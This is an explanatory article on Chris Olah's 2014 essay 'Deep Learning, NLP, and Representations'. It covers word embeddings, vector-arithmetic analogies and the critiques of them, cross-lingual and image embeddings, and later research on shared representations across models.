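# Chris Olah's 2014 essay "Deep Learning, NLP, and Representations"

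## What does the essay argue?

*Deep Learning, NLP, and Representations* is an essay by Chris Olah, a Canadian machine learning researcher, about why deep neural networks work as well as they do. He published it on his blog on July 7, 2014. Most of his examples come from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. Olah argues that these networks work well because they learn good ways of turning data into numbers, which nobody has to design by hand.

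By 2014, deep networks had overtaken older methods in much of computer vision, and were starting to do the same in speech recognition. Olah was in his early twenties and had no degree. He says in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree* that he had dropped out of university and in 2012 won a Thiel Fellowship, which gave him $100,000 to work on whatever he liked for two years. He spent about the first year on 3D printers, then joined a seminar in Toronto that the writer and scientist Michael Nielsen was running as practice for a textbook on neural networks. Olah was drawn to neural networks because they did things no one knew how to program, and because no one knew what was going on inside them. Around the time of the essay, he began a two-year internship at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, which then had about thirty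 people.

Olah wrote for a wide readership. TeLeMaCo (2016), a university catalogue of teaching materials, lists the essay as a basic text without prerequisites, suitable for linguists and humanists. This slightly understates the background needed, since Olah assumes his readers know roughly what a neural network is.

A neural network is a long calculation made up of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function to produce one number. Neurons are arranged in layers, and those in one layer take the outputs of the previous layer as input. Any layer between the input and the final output is called a hidden layer, and a deep network has several. The weights start out random. During training, a program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts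 each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many times. A representation is the form the data takes as it passes through the network, usually the list of numbers (the vector) that a layer produces for a given input.

### Universality and lookup tables

Olah begins by rejecting universality as an explanation for the success of neural networks, though it was a common one. Universality means that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired if it has enough neurons. Cybenko (1989) proved this for neurons with a smooth, S-shaped response. In *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, the textbook used for the Toronto seminar, Nielsen adds that networks generally can't approximate functions with sudden jumps this closely, although a continuous approximation is often good enough.

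Olah thinks people often quote the universality theorem and even more often misunderstand it. He shows why it holds using perceptrons, the simplest kind of neuron, which output 1 if their weighted sum passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network has three inputs, each either 0 or 1. There are eight possible combinations, and the hidden layer can have one neuron for each. For the combination (1, 0, 1), a neuron with weights +1, −1 and +1 and a threshold of 1.5 gets a sum of 2. Every other combination gives it a sum of at most 1, so it outputs 1 only for (1, 0, 1). The other seven neurons work the same way. If only the neurons whose combinations should produce a 1 are connected to the output, the network can compute any desired function of the three inputs.

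The resulting network is a lookup table whose size can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Thirty binary inputs have 2³⁰ possible combinations, so the table may need over a billion neurons. Olah says that fewer are usually enough in practice, because one neuron can cover several combinations, and several neurons with overlapping coverage can together pick out a single one. The proof is harder for smooth neurons, because they make it harder to isolate individual inputs, but the result still holds.

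A lookup table can reproduce any training data but doesn't help with other inputs. If the thirty-input network trains on a million different examples, less than 0.1% of the possible combinations, it can get them all right by using one hidden neuron per example. On every other input, no hidden neuron fires and the network outputs 0, whatever the right answer is. Universality guarantees only that some weights fit the examples, which is true of both this network and one that has captured the rule behind them. It doesn't guarantee that training will find either. Olah turns to words to explain why trained networks so often do well on inputs that were not in their training data.

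### How a network learns word vectors

Lookup tables work badly for language because even a very large text leaves out a great many sensible word sequences. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10²⁵ five-word sequences. A 2007 copy of English Wikipedia had about 631 million words, so it contained at most about 631 million of those sequences.

Olah focuses on the word embedding, a function W that assigns each word a vector, typically of 200 to 500 numbers. His examples are W("cat") = (0.2, −0.4, 0.7, …) and W("mat") = (0.0, 0.6, −0.1, …). W is a table with one row per word, and it stays small because each row stands for a single word rather than a whole sequence. The numbers start out random, and training adjusts them like any other weights.

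To train W one needs a task, and Olah's is to tell real text from damaged text. A program takes five-word sequences from Wikipedia, such as "cat sat on the mat", and in half of them swaps one word for a random one, which gives things like "cat sat song the mat". W turns each of the five words into its vector. A second module, R, takes the five vectors and outputs a single number, which should be 1 for an intact sequence and 0 for a damaged one:

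R(W("cat"), W("sat"), W("on"), W("the"), W("mat")) = 1

R(W("cat"), W("sat"), W("song"), W("the"), W("mat")) = 0

Each error leads to small changes in R's weights and in the rows of W for the five words involved. No one has to label the examples, because the program that corrupts some of them can record which ones it changed. Olah admits that the task is dull and its solution has few uses, but his aim is to learn W.

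The design comes from Bottou's *From Machine Learning to Machine Reasoning* (2011), which describes a system he built with Ronan Collobert and others. Olah simplified the design. *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (Collobert et al., 2011) gives the full version, which used windows of eleven words, always replaced the middle word, and gave each word a vector of 50 numbers. Training raised the intact window's score and lowered the damaged window's until they were at least one point apart, rather than aiming for outputs of 1 and 0. Once a pair had that gap, it caused no further changes. A training run on the 631 million words of Wikipedia took about four weeks.

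Similar words end up near each other even though the task doesn't explicitly require it. Olah explains this roughly as follows. Suppose training has covered "the wall is blue" many times and now reaches "the wall is red" for the first time. The vector for "red" is still close to random, so R's output may well be wrong. One easy way to correct this is to move "red" towards "blue", because R already gives the right output for the blue wall and, as a continuous function, gives similar outputs for similar vectors. Later sentences about red doors and red cars move "red" in the same direction. Few sentences move "song" towards "blue", because the two words seldom appear in the same contexts.

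Two words end up close together when they fit the same gaps in text. This is true of synonyms, but also of red and blue, which have different meanings. Collobert and colleagues published lists of nearest neighbours that support this. The table gives the three closest words for each of their six examples, first from a network trained only on sentences hand-labelled to show who did what to whom, and then from the one trained on Wikipedia.

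| Word | Labelled sentences only | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| France | persuade, Faw, Blackstock | Austria, Belgium, Germany |
| Jesus | thickets, Savary, sympathetic | God, Sati, Christ |
| Xbox | decadent, divo, Verus | Amiga, PlayStation, MSX |
| reddish | widescreen, Antica, shabby | greenish, bluish, pinkish |
| scratched | odd, Anchieta, emigration | nailed, smashed, punched |
| megabits | PPA, Uddin, biologically | octets, Mb/s, bit/s |

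In the word embedding trained on Wikipedia, "Satan" is the fourth-nearest neighbour of "Jesus". The ten nearest neighbours of "megabits" include "carats" and "amperes", presumably because all three words follow numbers.

Olah reproduces only the good lists, but the middle column matters for his argument because its vectors also came from optimising a network for a language task, and they are useless. Collobert and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of text, since many words occurred too few times in the labelled data for training to place them properly. Optimisation evidently needs a very large amount of data to produce useful neighbourhoods.

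### From one sentence to a hundred thousand

If W is well trained and each word in a five-word sequence belongs to a group of ten interchangeable words, swapping words within their groups gives 10⁵ = 100,000 sequences. They all give R nearly the same vectors, so a training step on one shifts R's output for all of them. For an eleven-word sequence, the number is 100 billion. The number of sequences that benefit grows exponentially with their length, while W needs only one more row for each word added to the vocabulary.

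Olah credits this argument to Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003), in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*. Their network predicted the next word in a text instead of detecting damage, but it also began with a table of word vectors that training adjusted. They were trying to overcome the curse of dimensionality. A full table of probabilities for ten-word sequences from a 100,000-word vocabulary would have 10⁵⁰ − 1 free parameters. The standard models of the day avoided this by combining short sequences, usually of three words, that had occurred often enough in the training text. Those models could not use the similarity between "cat" and "dog". In the network of Bengio and colleagues, a training sentence like "The cat is walking in the bedroom" also raises the probability of "A dog was running in a room", because each word in the first sentence has a counterpart with a similar vector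 in the second.

In an earlier conference paper under the same title, Bengio, Ducharme and Vincent tested the idea on the Brown corpus, about 1.2 million words of English. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is left choosing between, so lower is better. The best three-word model scored 348 and the network 265, or 258 when they averaged the two models' predictions. They also ran the network with word vectors computed beforehand from counts of which words occur in which contexts, and kept those vectors fixed during training. Perplexity rose to 345.8, barely better than the three-word model. Olah doesn't mention this comparison, but it is about as direct a test of his thesis as the early work offers, because the only difference was whether training could adjust the vectors, though it is only one experiment on a small corpus.

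The figure of 100,000 is an optimistic idealisation, because words that are interchangeable in one sentence may not be in another. If "goldfish" and "cat" have similar vectors, every training example of a cat on a mat also makes a goldfish on a mat look more like good English, and further examples are needed to correct this. The argument also covers only new combinations of familiar words, since a word that never occurs in training keeps its random vector. Olah compares this to people, who can understand a sentence they have never heard as long as they know the words.

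### Representation as the explanation

The neighbourhoods in W are by-products of training the network to do a different task. Olah considers this the great strength of neural networks. Many machine learning problems depend on having the data in a suitable form, and layered models seem to develop better forms on their own during training. In the rest of the essay, he looks for the same effect in the analogies that differences between word vectors appear to encode, in representations that serve several tasks or several kinds of data, and in recursive neural networks, which merge word vectors into vectors for whole sentences.

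This only partly resolves the puzzle about universality. It describes what a network can learn instead of a lookup table, but Olah doesn't explain why training would keep a network with enough neurons from memorising its data. In the Wikipedia experiment, the network's size alone may have prevented this. Collobert and colleagues had 5 million numbers in their table of word vectors and, on the dimensions they give, about 60,000 weights between those vectors and the hidden layer. That was too few to store the hundreds of millions of windows of text one by one. If a network were large enough to store them all, something other than size would have to explain why it didn't.

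The word results also provide little evidence that many layers help, because that same network had a single hidden layer of 100 neurons on top of the word vectors. They are good evidence that learning the representation helps.

Olah offers the idea as one possible answer, and warns that deep learning is a very young field in which theory is unsettled and views change quickly. He says he has heard that some linguists and language-processing researchers object to the results, the conclusions people draw from them, and the way people compare them with other methods. He doesn't feel able to present these objections properly, and asks for someone to do so in the comments.

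## Do differences between word vectors carry meaning?

A word embedding groups similar words and also seems to arrange words in regular patterns. Olah reports that the difference between the vectors for "woman" and "man" is roughly the same as the difference between those for "queen" and "king". In a later essay, *Visualizing Representations*, he writes that differences like these seem to encode analogies. If so, subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" should give something close to "queen".

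Two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the vectors are man = (1, 1), woman = (1.2, 4), king = (5, 1.5) and queen = (5.1, 4.3). Going from man to woman adds (0.2, 3). Adding the same amount to king gives (5.2, 4.5). No word has exactly that vector, but queen is 0.2 away, while the next nearest word, king, is 3 away. In this example the first number happens to track royalty and the second gender. In a real embedding, a difference is usually spread over hundreds of numbers, and researchers usually measure closeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors.

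An analogy test repeats this calculation for thousands of word pairs. An answer counts as correct only if the nearest word is exactly the expected one.

### The 2013 results

Olah relies on two 2013 papers that Tomas Mikolov wrote with different colleagues. For *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig took word vectors from a recurrent network, which processes text one word at a time and carries information forward from earlier words. They trained the network on 320 million words of broadcast news, then tested the vectors on 8,000 grammar questions, such as "good is to best as smart is to what?" Vectors with 640 numbers per word got 34.7% of the questions right: 54.8% for verbs, 25.2% for nouns and 21.0% for adjectives. Guessing would get a small fraction of one percent right. Vectors of the same size from latent semantic analysis, an older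 way of compressing word counts, got 11.3%.

Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, introduced two simpler models, which they released as the software word2vec. The continuous bag-of-words model (CBOW) averages the vectors of the four words on either side of a gap and predicts the missing word. Skip-gram does the reverse, taking one word and predicting those around it. Both leave out the hidden layer, which makes training much cheaper. For the new models, the team wrote 8,869 questions about meaning (capitals, currencies, family members) and 10,675 about grammar. They compared four models trained on the same 320 million words, again with 640 numbers per word:

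| Model | Meaning | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 9% | 36% |
| Feedforward network with a hidden layer | 23% | 53% |
| CBOW | 24% | 64% |
| Skip-gram | 55% | 59% |

A larger Skip-gram model, with 1,000 numbers per word and 6 billion words of Google News, reached 66.1% on meaning and 65.1% on grammar.

Olah reproduces a table of examples from this second paper. The pair France and Paris yields Rome for Italy and Tokyo for Japan, and the pair Einstein and scientist yields painter for Picasso. Some entries are wrong: the table matches "small" with "larger" instead of "smaller", uranium with plutonium instead of its chemical symbol, and France with tapas as the counterpart to Japan's sushi. Mikolov and colleagues put the table's accuracy at about 60% by their test's strict standard.

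They also tested Collobert and Weston's word vectors, which were trained by a method similar to the one Olah uses to explain W. These vectors scored 11.0%. Their small size, only 50 numbers per word, explains some of the gap. A CBOW model with vectors of that size, trained on 783 million words, scored 23.2% on questions restricted to common words. Still, a word embedding can place similar words near each other and do badly at analogies.

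### An unrequested side effect

Olah thinks the gender difference is less surprising than it looks. English sentences have to agree in gender, so people write "she is the aunt" but "he is the uncle". Vectors that record gender help a network trained to spot damaged text, which should classify "he is the aunt" as damaged. The same goes for singular and plural. *Deep Learning, NLP, and Representations* treats relations less tied to grammar, like the one between a country and its capital, as more remarkable. Olah stresses that the matching differences, like the neighbourhoods, are side effects of training.

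Gender agreement explains why the vectors should contain gender, but not why the difference between male and female words should be constant. A network could record gender one way for royalty and another way for relatives, and still detect the damaged sentences.

In the second paper, Mikolov and colleagues write that they designed their models to maximise the accuracy of this vector arithmetic. The training task didn't include analogies, but they chose among models by testing for the property that Olah presents as a by-product.

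### Analogies from word counts

Less than two weeks before Olah's essay, Levy and Goldberg (2014) published one of the objections that he left for others to explain. In *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, they got similar analogies without a neural network.

Levy and Goldberg took 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and counted how often each of 189,533 words appeared one or two places before or after each of the others. Each word's vector was a list of its associations, about 760,000 numbers long and mostly zeros. They measured association by pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how many times more often two words occur together than they would by chance, and replaced negative values with zero. For comparison, they trained Skip-gram vectors of 600 numbers on the same text.

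With the usual arithmetic, Skip-gram got 62.7% of the Mikolov questions right and the counts got 45.1%. Levy and Goldberg then showed that, for vectors of length 1, looking for the word x nearest to king − man + woman is the same as looking for the x that maximises

cos(x, king) − cos(x, man) + cos(x, woman).

The answer should resemble "king" and "woman" but not "man". Written this way, the method has an obvious weakness, because one large similarity can swamp the other two. Asked "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", both kinds of vectors gave Mosul, which is so similar to Baghdad that its being a city hardly counted against it. Levy and Goldberg multiplied the two wanted similarities and divided by the unwanted one instead. This turned Mosul into Iraq and raised the scores to 66.7% for Skip-gram and 68.2% for the counts. Accuracy varied much more between relations than between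 the two kinds of vectors:

| Relation | Skip-gram | Word counts |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals of well-known countries | 90.5% | 99.4% |
| US city and state | 57.0% | 64.7% |
| Male and female family words | 76.5% | 60.1% |
| Country and currency | 14.6% | 10.5% |
| Adjective and comparative | 86.1% | 77.9% |
| Adjective and adverb | 24.3% | 14.0% |
| Past tense | 65.8% | 48.9% |
| Singular and plural nouns | 72.2% | 76.1% |

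Levy and Goldberg conclude that the neural network preserves patterns already present in the counts and doesn't discover new ones. This weakens the analogies as evidence for Olah's thesis, since he presents them as emerging from optimising a network. But it doesn't rule out a more modest version of the thesis, since training evidently made the patterns more compact and easier to use. Under plain addition, the method Olah describes, the trained vectors did far better than the counts, with 600 numbers per word instead of 760,000.

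### What the test measures

Suppose the four vectors are man = (1, 1), woman = (1, 1.4), king = (5, 1.5) and queen = (5.5, 1.5). The two gender differences, woman − man and queen − king, are at right angles, so they share no common direction. King − man + woman gives (5, 1.9), and the nearest word is king itself. But the standard test excludes the three input words, so the answer becomes queen, the next nearest word, and counts as correct.

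Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, used Skip-gram vectors and the Mikolov questions to measure how often the nearest word is one of the input words. When he allowed input words as answers, the nearest word was the third one (the "king" of the question) 93% of the time and the second (the "woman") 5% of the time. Mikolov and colleagues had said that they excluded the input words, and Linzen grants that a person solving the analogy would do so too. But he argues that excluding them makes success weaker evidence about the geometry of the vectors.

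He therefore compared the method with simpler ones that don't use the difference. The full method scored 60% on average. Ignoring the first two words and returning the nearest neighbour of the third scored 24%, and ignoring only the first word scored 31%. For plurals, the nearest neighbour alone was right 70% of the time, because a plural like "bananas" is already close to its singular. Even subtracting the difference instead of adding it gave the right plural 45% of the time.

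Linzen also reversed the questions. If the difference between a city and its state were constant, it should work equally well in both directions, but accuracy fell from 69% to 17% when the question went from state to city. This is an unfair test because a state has many cities. But accuracy also fell, from 90% to 53%, for well-known capitals, which match countries one to one.

These results mean the headline accuracies overstate how regular the differences are. The differences still have some use, because the full method beat the simpler ones in every category. The margin was widest, at over 40 percentage points, for vectors trained on only two words of context on each side, even though those vectors had the lowest overall score.

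*The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) used a broader test, with 98,000 questions covering 40 relations. Its main vectors came from GloVe, another popular method based on word co-occurrence. Accuracy was 59% for inflections such as plurals and verb endings, 26% for facts about the world, and 8% for words derived from others, such as "homeless" from "home". Accuracy fell as the words got further apart.

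Analogies also failed for a reason other than distance. Rogers and colleagues tried to get from "marry" to "remarry" using ten other pairs of verbs. "Apply" and "reapply" gave the right answer, but the other nine pairs gave wrong ones. For example, "tell" and "retell" led to "betrothed", and "discover" and "rediscover" led to "marrying". The distance from "marry" to "remarry" was the same every time, so the vector differences within the other pairs must have varied. However, the right answer often scored only slightly below the wrong one.

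This is evidence against the claim that every relation corresponds to a constant difference between vectors, but not against the broader claim that the vectors contain information about these relations. Rogers and colleagues also tested a method that learns from many examples what a class of words, such as words for women, has in common, then picks the word in that class closest to "king". It did considerably better than vector arithmetic, and excluding the input words made little difference to its results.

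*Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) tries to separate the real regularity from the flaws of the test. If countries form one cluster and capitals another, the difference between almost any country and any capital points in a similar direction, even when the capital belongs to another country. This may explain part of the success of word embeddings. But for the relations in the test that Rogers and colleagues used, several standard embeddings also give differences that are more alike in direction for correctly matched pairs than for mismatched ones. The agreement is weak. Differences for the same relation are generally closer to perpendicular than to parallel, so "roughly the same difference" is too strong as a general description.

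### Word vectors without depth

Another objection concerns the word "deep". Manning (2015), in *Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning*, argues that the gains in language processing so far had come less from hierarchies of increasingly abstract representations than from representing words as vectors. He points out that using word2vec or GloVe vectors isn't the same as building a deep learning model. The table of four models above supports him, since the two without a hidden layer had the best scores, or came within a point of them, on both kinds of question.

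Manning's view fits half of Olah's thesis well. He considers a dense measure of similarity between all words extremely useful, for much the same reason as Olah: it helps a model generalise. Word2vec supports the other half, about layers, no more than Collobert and colleagues' network does with its single hidden layer. Manning did expect deep models to become useful for language, and saw early signs of this in machine translation.

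### Where the pattern comes from

Since count-based and neural word vectors produce similar analogies, the explanation is probably how words occur together. Levy and Goldberg suggest that a word has several aspects, each reflected in the words that appear near it. The most common contexts they found shared by "woman" and "queen" included "she", "her" and a long list of women's names, which is close to what Olah's argument from agreement implies.

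*Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) discusses a more exact condition for an analogy to hold. For every word w in the vocabulary,

p(w | king) / p(w | queen) ≈ p(w | man) / p(w | woman),

where p(w | king) is the probability of finding w near "king". If "she" is three times as common near "queen" as near "king", it should also be three times as common near "woman" as near "man". "Crown" may be much more common near royalty, but the ratio between the sexes should still match. Taking logarithms turns equal ratios into equal differences. In a full table of PMI values, the row for "king" minus the row for "queen" is a list of the logarithms of these ratios, one for each w. If the condition holds exactly, it's identical to the row for "man" minus the row for "woman". Vectors that compress the table accurately keep the equality.

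To explain why the ratios should match, an earlier theory by Arora and colleagues (2016) assumed that word meanings are spread evenly in all directions of a space. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) object that the main directions of variation in the PMI table would then be equally strong, but those measured on Wikipedia differ widely. They assume instead that each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female, and that each attribute independently affects which words appear near it. How often two words occur together, relative to chance, is then a product with one factor per attribute.

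In a simple case, sharing a gender multiplies how often two words appear together by 1.5, and differing in gender multiplies it by 0.5. The factors for royalty are 1.8 and 0.2. "She", which is female and not royal, gets 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 with "queen" and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 with "king". With "woman" and "man" it gets 2.7 and 0.9. The ratio of the female word's value to the male word's is 3 in both pairs, because the royalty factor cancels out. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with a separate term for each attribute, so changing one attribute shifts the vector by the same amount whatever the others are. Korchinski and colleagues prove that analogies are then exact, provided the vectors have enough dimensions to hold all the attributes.

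Their model also explains why logarithms matter. Without them, the table contains separate patterns for combinations of attributes, such as "royal and female". Vectors with more dimensions pick up these patterns, which spoil the analogies. On Wikipedia text, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, vectors built from the logarithms of the ratios did better on analogies than vectors built from the raw ratios.

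A more surprising prediction is that analogies should still work even if the text never mentions "king" and "queen" together. Eight attributes give 256 possible words and a table of 65,536 entries, only 256 of which link words that differ in gender alone. The relation also shows in how each of the two words occurs with all the others. Korchinski and colleagues deleted the entries for matching pairs from the Wikipedia table, and accuracy hardly changed.

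Real words are less regular than this. "Bank" has several meanings, and some attributes only apply to certain kinds of word. But the theory does suggest why "remarry" was so difficult. If adding "re-" changes which words occur near "tell" in a different way from "marry", the ratios don't match and there is no constant difference to find. The theory also explains Olah's side effect. Training produces vectors that reflect which words occur together, and to a large extent this also produces the analogies, even though they weren't a training goal.

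### Word arithmetic in Llama-2-7b

Large language models produce a new vector for each word at every layer, and the vector depends on the preceding text. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested whether Mikolov's arithmetic works on these vectors in Llama-2-7b, a model from Meta with about 7 billion weights. For countries and capitals, they put each name after the words "She travelled to", so that the model would treat it as a place, and recorded the vector at the end of the name. They then added and subtracted these vectors.

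The best accuracy for capitals was around 50%. One likely reason is that the vectors also contain other information, such as how a word is spelled. Feucht and colleagues had previously identified two groups of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. One group copies the meanings of whole words and the other copies text literally. They used each group's weights to build a matrix that picks out the part of a vector those heads use.

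After they applied the matrix for meanings, the arithmetic found capitals about as accurately as the model did when prompted with the same task. The matrix for literal text raised accuracy from about 30% to about 80% for pairs such as "code" and "coding". At least for these relations, constant differences exist in this much deeper network, but they are far clearer in the relevant part of the vector than in the whole.

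## Can one representation serve several tasks, languages, images and whole sentences?

A word embedding is mostly valuable if its vectors help with tasks other than the one it was trained on. *Deep Learning, NLP, and Representations* describes this reuse as one of the main tricks of deep learning. A network first learns task A using a word embedding W and a second module. A researcher then keeps W, attaches a new module and trains it on task B, which may have far fewer examples. This is called pretraining or transfer learning. In multi-task learning, both tasks adjust the same W. Either way, W can learn from more than one kind of data.

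Zou, Socher and colleagues (2013), in *Bilingual Word Embeddings for Phrase-Based Machine Translation*, tested whether vectors for 100,000 Chinese words, trained on one task, could help with another. A simple network used the vectors to find names in text. With rough starting vectors based on English translations, its F1 score, which combines the share of names it found with the share of its answers that were right, was 0.41. The score rose to 0.58 after the vectors were also trained on a large amount of Chinese text. The best systems of the time scored higher, but the gain came from training on a task unrelated to finding names.

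### Two languages in one space

Zou and colleagues mainly aimed to build a shared representation for English and Chinese. They started with existing English word vectors and translated texts in which software had matched up the words. Each Chinese word's initial vector was an average of the vectors of the English words matched with it, weighted by how often each match occurred. For example, a word matched with "lake" 300 times and "pond" 100 times would start about three quarters of the way from "pond" to "lake".

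Training then reduced two errors at once. For the Chinese vectors, the total was

J = J_context + 50 × ‖V_zh − A V_en‖².

The first term is the error on damaged Chinese text. In the second, V_zh and V_en are the tables of Chinese and English vectors, and each row of A gives the share of a Chinese word's matches that went to each English word. This term grows as the vectors of Chinese words move away from those of their translations. The English vectors had a similar pair of terms.

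Known translations end up close together because the second term requires it. Olah reports that translations nobody supplied also end up close together, which he finds more interesting. Similar words are close together within each language, so an unmatched Chinese word is near Chinese words that are already aligned with their known translations. And if the difference between male and female words is roughly constant in both languages, lining up the male words should roughly line up the female ones too. Olah suspects that languages have a similar overall shape, and that lining up enough words brings the rest into line.

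The experiment is weaker evidence for this than the essay suggests. Zou and colleagues matched words across the two languages by finding the nearest vector, and the error rate was 0.59 with the translation term and 0.71 without it. But the test sentences came from the translation system's training data, and they reported no separate score for translations withheld from training.

The practical benefits were also small. Adding the bilingual vectors to a translation system raised its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 30.01 to 30.49. Vectors trained without the translation term reached 30.40, so most of the gain didn't depend on it. For comparison, a similar system's scores had a standard deviation of 0.29. In the test on names, the translation term lowered the score from 0.58 to 0.52. Sharing a space with English seems to have made the Chinese vectors less useful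 for that task, although they did slightly better at predicting which Chinese words people judge to be similar.

### Placing images among words

In *Zero-Shot Learning Through Cross-Modal Transfer*, Socher, Ganjoo and colleagues (2013) trained a small network to turn a picture into the word vector of its label, so that a picture of a dog would land near "dog" in the space of word vectors. They used existing word vectors of 50 numbers each. The pictures were tiny photographs in ten classes. They trained the network on eight of the ten classes and held out the other two, for example cats and trucks.

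The word "cat" still has a vector because it occurs in text. The model mapped cat pictures near dogs and horses, and far from cars and ships. When "cat" and "truck" were the only possible answers, choosing the nearer word was right about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This method worked badly when the two unseen classes were cats and dogs, because no other class resembled both closely enough to help separate them.

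The task is much harder when all ten classes are possible answers, since a picture from an unseen class, such as cat, can easily be misclassified as a known one, such as dog. Socher and colleagues therefore added a step that estimates whether a picture belongs to a new class. At a setting that kept accuracy on the eight known classes at 70%, accuracy on unseen classes was between 15% and 30%, compared with 10% for guessing. In a separate test with only unseen classes as answers, adding random nouns to the possible answers made little difference, but adding close neighbours of "cat", such as "kitten" and "rabbit", lowered accuracy.

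Olah thought that eight classes were too few to pin down the relation between pictures and words. Frome, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *DeViSE*, used 1,000. They removed the last layer of a strong image classifier and trained the rest, with a new final layer, to produce Skip-gram vectors. They then tested it on pictures from classes it had never trained on:

| Possible answers | First guess right | Right answer in first 20 | One random guess |
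|---|---|---|---|
| 1,589 unseen labels, closest to the known ones | 6.0% | 36.4% | 0.06% |
| 7,860 unseen labels | 1.7% | 12.5% | 0.01% |
| All 20,841 unseen labels | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.005% |

These results are far above chance but too low to be much use for naming objects. They also depend on leaving out the known labels. When Frome and colleagues included those labels, the 6.0% result fell to 0.8%.

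Their best evidence for Olah's thesis is a control in which each label had a random vector instead of one learned from text. On known classes, the control's first guess was right 52.4% of the time, compared with 53.2% for the network with learned vectors. But the control's other guesses were less closely related to the right answer, and it generalised substantially worse to unseen classes.

Olah compares this to a person who has never seen an Aesculapian snake or an armadillo but could still tell which was which in a photograph. The comparison is fair to the networks, which placed unfamiliar pictures in roughly the right area but were much less reliable at distinguishing between things in it.

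Socher and colleagues also found some evidence that layers help. In a larger test with six unseen classes, a mapping with a hidden layer picked the right class 52.7% of the time, compared with 42.2% for a mapping without a hidden layer.

### Features shared between languages

Large language models train on many languages, usually without a separate training objective that makes the representations of translations similar. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study by researchers at Anthropic, found a mixture of language-specific and language-independent circuits in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit here is a group of connected features, and a feature is a property of the input that the network represents. The language-independent circuits were more prominent in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller, less capable model.

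In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, researchers asked a model for the opposite of a word in several languages, then changed features inside the model. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with those for "synonym", "small" with "hot", or one language with another, the answer changed to match. The synonym feature had to be about four times as active as normal for the swap to work, and this threshold was similar across languages. That suggests the languages use the same feature, because if each had its own copy, there would be no particular reason for the thresholds to match.

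*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeats the study of opposites on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using individual neurons. It reports hundreds of neurons that strongly encode the language, and tens that encode either the word's meaning or the relation asked for. The neurons for meaning are in the early and middle layers, while those for language are in layers throughout the model, especially near the end. This fits the model computing much of the answer in a form shared across languages, then putting it into the right language.

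*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that models retrained with different proportions of English formed shared representations even when no language dominated. This suggests that the shared form isn't just English, which dominates the training text of many models. The result supports Olah's idea of a common structure better than the 2013 bilingual experiment does, because no one had to specify which words should be close. Ordinary training text may contain some translations, though, which probably helped the models form shared representations a little.

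### Do separately trained networks share a geometry?

If good representations reflect the structure of the data, networks trained separately should learn similar ones. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models' representations become more alike as the models become more capable, even when some process images and others text.

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this on text encoders, networks that turn a whole passage into one vector. They encoded a million passages with one encoder and a million different ones with another, then trained a translator between the two spaces without any matching pairs. Researchers had already translated word embeddings between languages, but usually relied on overlapping vocabularies.

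The translator, vec2vec, maps both kinds of vector into a common space and out again. It is trained to meet several conditions: a second network should be unable to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, translating there and back should return the original, and passages that are similar before translation should be similar afterwards. Removing any of the main conditions reduced the results to about chance.

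Jha and colleagues tested the translator by giving new passages to both encoders and checking whether each translated vector was closest to the right one out of 8,192. For encoders built on different base models, the match was correct 82% to 100% of the time with translation and almost never without it. Encoders built on the same base model matched at least 99% of the time even without translation, so they are a weak test of the method.

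The translator was trained on questions and Wikipedia text. On medical records, its accuracy in translating between different base models ranged from 1% to 60%. Translations into the space of CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, were right at most 35% of the time. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. The experiment is good evidence that text encoders trained for similar purposes share a geometry, but weak evidence that this geometry is universal.

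For models that differ more, the results depend heavily on how researchers measure similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that common measures give larger networks higher scores even when their representations are unrelated. One reason is that vectors with more numbers allow more chance resemblances. Another is that researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, and deeper networks have more layers to compare.

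Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling one network's items, so that a picture of a dog might be paired with a caption about a bridge, and repeating the comparison. They counted only similarity above the level of the shuffled versions. The trend towards greater similarity then largely disappeared for measures based on the overall geometry, but it remained for a measure of how many of an item's nearest neighbours are the same in both networks. With 1,001 items and ten neighbours each, chance gives an overlap of 1%.

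*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison mixed up two properties of the neighbour measure, which is local and also ignores exact distances. The paper therefore compares the links in each network's minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the items with the smallest total length. More capable models increasingly had the same links, so the similarity extends beyond small neighbourhoods. The similarity was much weaker when the lengths of the links also had to match.

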